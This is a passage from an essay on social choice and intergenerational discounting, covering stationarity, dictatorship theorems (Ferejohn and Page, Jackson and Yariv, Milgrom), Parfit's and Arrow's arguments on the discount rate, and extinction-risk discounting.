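- (a, c, b, b, …) ~ (a, b, b, b, …), because both are as good as constant c.
- (c, b, b, …) ~ (b, b, b, …), by stationarity, with a deleted.

The last line contradicts restricted dominance, because c is below b.

### Keeping stationarity

A criterion can be stationary and still satisfy Chichilnisky's two axioms if it gives up strong Pareto. Asheim and Mitra's sustainable discounted utilitarianism does this by discounting the future only when the future is better off than the present. Write x′ for stream x without its first generation. If we measure well-being directly, the score S satisfies

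S(x) = the smaller of (1 − β)x₁ + βS(x′) and S(x′).

With β at 0.9, B scores 0.9ᵀ and A scores 0, so B ranks higher for every T. But A now ranks no higher than a stream of zeros, because the criterion ignores generation one's well-being when that generation is better off than those who follow. Asheim and Ekeland report that in Ramsey's model this criterion preserves any stock larger than the one the discounted path leads to. Later generations have no reason to abandon the plan, so there is no need to model their choices as a game.

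Another possibility is to keep strong Pareto and give up continuity. Asheim and colleagues describe a criterion that ranks every stream with an infinite total of well-being above every stream with a finite total. It compares streams with infinite totals by their discounted sums, and streams with finite totals by their undiscounted sums. This is stationary, because adding or deleting one generation never changes whether the total is infinite. B's total is infinite and A's is 1, so B ranks higher for every T. But this no longer holds if we replace every 0 in the two streams with 0.01, because both totals are then infinite and A ranks higher again once T reaches 22.

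Their other example of this kind fails because it is not stationary. It adds a bonus of 0.5 to the normalized discounted sum if every generation has at least 0.5. With β at 0.5, a constant 0.5 scores 1 and (1, 1, 0, 0, …) scores 0.75. Putting a 0 in front of both reverses the ranking, because neither gets the bonus and they score 0.25 and 0.375.

Asheim and colleagues also conjectured that the conflict they had found between stationarity and equal treatment would remain even if the scores of constant streams could jump anywhere. In October 2026, Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti refuted this by constructing a counterexample in *The existence of anonymous, stationary, monotone social welfare functions satisfying restricted dominance*.

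Dubey and colleagues' criterion uses a fixed list of all the fractions between 0 and 1, which begins 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 3/4. To compare two streams, we count how many generations in each fall below 1/2, and the stream with fewer is better. If the counts are equal, or both infinite, we count the generations below 1/3, then those below 2/3, and so on. They also show how to turn the sequence of counts into a single score.

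The criterion treats all generations equally because rearranging them, even infinitely many of them, does not change the counts. It is stationary because adding the same first generation to two streams either raises both counts by one or leaves both unchanged, and an infinite count stays infinite. It satisfies restricted dominance because some fraction on the list always lies between the lower level and the higher one. It also ranks B above A for every T, since only T generations in B fall below any given fraction, while infinitely many in A do.

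However, the criterion fails strong Pareto. It ranks P and Q as equal, and still does if we raise Q's first generation from 0 to 1. In general, a gain to one generation is sure to raise the criterion's value only if that generation starts below the lim inf of the stream.

The score also jumps at every fraction on the list. For example, lowering a constant stream from 0.5 to 0.499 puts every generation below 1/2. A constant 0.5 also ranks above a stream in which generation one has 0.49 and everyone else has 1, because 0.49 is below 1/2. That ranking would be reversed if the list began with 1/3 and 2/3 instead.

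## Using the theorem in an argument about discounting

Critics can use the theorem to argue that discounting is unfair, because discounting implies stationarity, and stationarity makes generation one a dictator under Arrow's conditions. Choosing a lower discount rate doesn't avoid the problem, since the discounted sum is stationary for every discount factor between 0 and 1. Packel made this point in 1980, writing that "no discount rate", however close the discount factor comes to one, "can be fair under the assumptions we have used". He doubted that it made sense to debate which rate is fair.

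Packel also wrote that the criticism "must be tempered somewhat", because real decisions seldom follow a fixed rule that covers every possible profile, and people apply discount rates in more specialized ways than the model allows. But the inference also fails within the model, which is a more basic problem.

### Why the discounted sum has no dictator

Set β to 0.9 and compare these streams of well-being:

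(0.5, 0, 0, 0, …)
(0, 1, 0, 0, …)

The first scores 0.5 and the second 0.9, so the discounted sum ranks the second higher. A selfish generation one would prefer the first, so generation one isn't a dictator. Steeper discounting doesn't change this. Even with β at 0.01, (0, 1, 0, …) ranks above (0.005, 0, 0, …). For any positive discount factor, a gain to generation two can outweigh a small enough gain to generation one.

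The discounted sum ranks the four streams in Ferejohn and Page's proof as the theorem requires. With 1 for a and 0 for b, aP scores 5.74, P 5.26, Q 4.74 and bQ 4.26. The next step of the proof fails for the discounted sum. Generation 1 and the even generations prefer aP, the odd generations from 3 onward prefer bQ, and aP ranks higher. Ferejohn and Page infer from this that the first group wins whenever the two groups disagree. But it wins here only because its discounted gains add up to 5.74 and the other group's discounted losses to 4.26. If each member of the first group gained 0.1 instead of 1, the discounted gains would add up to 0.57, and the other group would win.

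Arrow's framework cannot represent this change. A profile records which stream each generation prefers but not by how much, so the generations' preferences are the same in both cases, and independence requires the same social ranking. The discounted sum gives different rankings because it depends on the size of one generation's gain relative to another's loss, so the theorem does not apply to it.

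Anyone who thinks such comparisons are meaningless cannot use this escape. But they cannot discount well-being either, because giving one generation's well-being a fraction of another's weight makes sense only if both have a common unit. They could still discount something measurable, such as catches of fish, but a discounted sum of catches ignores preferences. It would favour large catches even if every generation preferred small ones, which violates weak Pareto.

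A defender of the charge might also say that generation one need not be selfish. If it ranks streams by their discounted sum, a society that discounts at the same rate will always agree with it. Agreement alone doesn't make generation one a dictator, because a dictator gets its way whatever it prefers, and this society would keep using the discounted sum even if generation one turned selfish. The charge is more serious if society discounts because generation one wants it to. Governments come close to this when they base the discount rate on how impatient living people are.

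A weaker complaint survives in any case. The discounted sum is still a dictatorship of the present in Chichilnisky's sense.

### A zero rate is stationary too

An undiscounted sum, where it is defined, also satisfies stationarity, because deleting a first outcome that two streams share subtracts the same amount from both totals. *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes* (2017) lists stationarity among five conditions that the overtaking criterion and two other undiscounted criteria satisfy. The criterion that Dubey and colleagues constructed is also stationary and treats all generations alike. Even a discount factor of 2, which doubles the weight of each successive generation, gives a stationary ranking of streams that differ for only finitely many generations.

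If stationarity were enough to make a criterion unfair, all of these criteria would be unfair. The theorem alone is therefore no reason to prefer a zero discount rate to a positive one. The premise that swapping two generations' well-being should make no difference would rule out discounting, but it would do so without the theorem. With a discount factor β of 0.9, for example, moving a single good period from generation one to generation two lowers the score from 1 to 0.9.

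### People with different discount rates

Several later results also connect discounting with a dictator, but they concern conflicts between patient and impatient people. Jackson and Yariv (2015), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, studied groups whose members share one stream of consumption and discount it at different rates. In a 2011 draft, Jackson and Yariv gave the example of Constantine, who has a discount factor of 0.5, and Patience, who has one of 0.8. The two decide by adding up their discounted utilities:

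| Choice | Total for 10 units | Total for 15 units a day later |
|---|---|---|
| Starting today | 10 + 10 = 20 | 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5 |
| Starting tomorrow | 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 | 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35 |

The group takes the 10 units if the choice starts today, but plans to wait for the 15 if it starts tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, the group reverses its decision, even though each member deciding alone would be consistent.

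Jackson and Yariv proved that any method of combining such people's utilities that respects unanimous preferences has this problem, unless it follows a single member, the dictator. The dictator could be Constantine or Patience, and since they live at the same time, the result is not about earlier and later generations. In the draft's laboratory experiments, about three quarters of the subjects who chose for a group were biased toward the present, and fewer than 2 percent were consistent over time.

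The couple could keep to their plan by changing the weights. If Constantine's utility counts for 0.5 tomorrow and Patience's for 0.8, tomorrow's comparison is again 13 against 13.35, and they wait. This gives up time invariance, because the couple no longer apply the same criterion every day. *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto* (Feng and Ke, 2018) credits Millner and Heal with showing that the impossibility disappears if a planner only has to be time-consistent.

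In the last week of his life, Arrow described a new impossibility theorem for environmental policy to Paul Milgrom, who completed it in *Kenneth Arrow's Last Theorem* (2024). A finite number of dynasties, each with a different discount factor, choose a policy that specifies what to do in each state of the environment. Any state can follow any other, and the policy may not depend on the date. The theorem shows that if no alternative would make one dynasty better off without making another worse off, the policy must be a single dynasty's favourite.

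The proof starts from the fact that an efficient policy maximizes some weighted sum of the dynasties' utilities. As time passes, the impatient dynasties' weights shrink relative to the most patient one's. If Constantine and Patience were dynasties that started with equal weights, his would be less than 1 percent of hers after ten periods. But the policy is the same at every date, so it must also maximize the sum under the distant future's weights, when only the most patient dynasty with any weight still counts.

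Milgrom points out that this "dictator" is not a dictator in Arrow's sense. It gets its favourite policy under one set of preferences, but a different dynasty might get its own under another. Ferejohn and Page's dictator is the same generation under every set of preferences, and its power comes from being first rather than from patience, as in Milgrom's case.

Feng and Ke found a way to discount without ignoring anyone. Their model has several people in each generation, who care about their own period and later ones. In earlier results, the planner had to share any preference held by everyone in the current generation. Feng and Ke require this only for preferences held by everyone in every generation.

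To see how this helps, suppose that each generation has one member, who discounts later generations' well-being by a factor of 0.8. Write V₁ for generation one's overall utility, including its concern for later generations, V₂ for generation two's, and so on. A planner with a discount factor of 0.9 then maximizes

W = V₁ + 0.1V₂ + 0.09V₃ + 0.081V₄ + …

Every generation's preferences have a positive weight. If the planner used 0.8 instead, W would equal V₁, and only generation one's preferences would count. At 0.7, the weights on later generations would be negative. So a planner who is as impatient as living people sides completely with generation one, but a more patient planner can discount the future without doing so.

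Feng and Ke show that with different people in each generation, the planner's discount factor generally has to exceed that of the most patient person, at least if the horizon is long. If everyone has the same tastes and differs only in patience, it only has to exceed that of the least patient. They take the general result to support a near-zero discount rate. But counting everyone is a weak requirement, since generation fifty's preferences in the example get about 0.06 percent of the weight that generation one's get.

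The same problem arises for artificial agents. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, considers agents that serve several objectives or successive generations of users. In one example, an agent discounts play steeply and work only slightly. It would do best to play once and then work forever, but it faces the same choice every day and so plays forever. Adjusting the weights over time, as Constantine and Patience could, solves this but commits the agent to the first period's plan. Pitis cites Ferejohn and Page for the danger of a first-period dictatorship, although this method adds up utilities and so falls outside their theorem. Pitis proposes "historical discounting", which mixes the inherited weights with current ones so that early preferences gradually fade. In a test where tastes changed over the first ten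 periods, an agent that kept 90 percent of the inherited weights at each step scored 3.105 out of a possible 3.2 by the first period's standards and still adapted to the new tastes.

### Discounting and the long-run future

*An Attack on the Social Discount Rate* (Parfit 1981), the best-known philosophical attack on discounting, argues without social choice theory that a difference in timing has no moral importance in itself. At 5 percent a year, one death next year counts for as much as about 16,000 deaths in 200 years. Parfit thought that people who accept such rates usually have some other reason in mind, which only roughly correlates with time. Later effects may be less certain, but predictions don't become less reliable at a fixed rate per year. Later people may be richer, but that reason disappears if they turn out to be poorer. It can be better to receive money early and reinvest it,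 but nobody can reinvest the enjoyment of countryside that an airport would destroy. Parfit wanted to count each of these reasons separately. He added that no one proposes a discount rate for distance, even though our obligations are often strongest to people who live near us.

Unlike the theorem, this argument distinguishes a zero rate from a positive one, and it doesn't need an endless future. Russell, in *Problems for Impartiality*, says that Parfit's principle of equal concern for people wherever and whenever they live has been very influential in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Some philosophers disagree with Parfit. Mogensen (2019), in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, defends discounting for kinship, on which a generation may favour its closer descendants. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special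 obligations*, goes further, arguing that nearness in time always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save lives.

Arrow's own case for discounting was about the sacrifice that could be required without it. In *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* (1995), he accepted that treating all generations alike is a reasonable moral demand. But suppose only the first generation can invest, and each unit it gives up yields a small return to every later generation forever. Without discounting, any sacrifice is worthwhile, because a finite loss produces an infinite total gain. If we discount at a pure rate of 1 percent per generation and ignore differences in wealth, the investment is worthwhile only if the return exceeds 1 percent.

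Arrow anticipated the objection that this investment is artificial, and turned to Ramsey's growth model, in which every generation can invest. Under plausible assumptions about how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer, a pure discount rate of zero would require society to save at least two thirds of its income. He called this an "incredible and unacceptable strain" and tentatively proposed a rate of about 1 percent a year. At that rate, well-being keeps 61 percent of its weight after fifty years and less than a hundredth of 1 percent after a thousand.

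Parfit had already answered this kind of argument. He held that if no generation is obliged to make extreme sacrifices, we should say so rather than treat later benefits as less important. Suppose we could prevent either a minor catastrophe soon or a major one much later, at the same cost. A discount rate might favour preventing the minor one, but the limit on sacrifice gives no reason to do so. His answer seems right as far as it goes. Arrow suggested something close to this, that each generation may favour itself while treating all later ones alike. He argued that if successive generations act on this view, each anticipating what the next will do, their saving can look as if they were discounting at a constant rate, although none of them is.

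The risk of extinction gives a different reason to discount. If each generation has a 90 percent chance of being followed by another, generation two exists with probability 0.9, generation three with probability 0.81, and so on. Even with no preference for earlier generations, the expected total of well-being is then the discounted sum with β at 0.9. If the probabilities are right, Parfit's objection does not apply, because the discount reflects probability and not time.

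Discounting by the probability of survival also fits an old test of impartiality from William Vickrey and John Harsanyi, who asked what someone would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone in society. With infinitely many people, equal chances are impossible because they could not add up to one. But if the expected number of people is finite, we can give everyone the same chance, conditional on their generation existing. Each generation's weight is then proportional to the probability that humanity survives to that generation. If there is also some chance that humanity never dies out, the endless future needs a separate weight, which is one interpretation of the long-run term in Chichilnisky's formula.

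This kind of discounting is stationary only if the risk of extinction is constant. If the risk falls over time, later weights shrink more slowly than earlier ones, and the first step of the argument against discounting fails as well.

Growiec and Prettner (2025) point out in *The Paradox of Doom* that a higher risk of extinction can give people less reason to invest in preventing it, because they value the future less. In their model, having children can offset the risk of individual death but not the risk of extinction, so a family line of constant size discounts at exactly the extinction rate. If the risk is 1 percent a year, humanity can expect about 100 more years, and cutting this year's risk by 0.1 percentage points adds about a tenth of a year. If the risk is 0.2 percent, the same cut adds about half a year. The paradox depends on the danger persisting, because surviving this year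 is worth much more if the risk is high now but would soon fall.

Effective altruists have also used dictatorship results in writing on infinite ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes with infinite well-being. They rely on Chichilnisky's dictatorship of the present, but they don't always use it to condemn discounting. Some consider discounting more reasonable than philosophers usually allow, because every criterion for infinite streams must lack some attractive property. Ferejohn and Page's theorem seems to be absent from longtermist writing, which gives great moral weight to the long-run future. It also seems to be absent from work on AI, apart from Pitis's paper.

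### If the future is finite

Suppose there will be exactly a million generations. The 1978 stationarity condition no longer makes sense as it stands, because deleting the first outcome leaves a stream that is one generation too short. The proof fails too, since moving P one period later leaves no period for its last outcome. Arrow's original theorem still implies a dictator, but the dictator could be any generation, even the last. Comparing amounts of well-being avoids that result, just as it does in the infinite case.

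Chichilnisky's test also stops being useful, because the opening stretch can now include all million generations, so every criterion counts as a dictatorship of the present. The undiscounted sum can now rank any two streams, gives every generation equal weight, and rises whenever one generation gains and none loses, so the technical obstacles to a zero discount rate disappear.

The moral disagreement over discounting hardly changes. With discounting, one good period for the first generation can still outweigh good periods for almost every later generation. Without it, the first generation should still give up a unit of well-being whenever doing so gives each later generation slightly more than a millionth of a unit.
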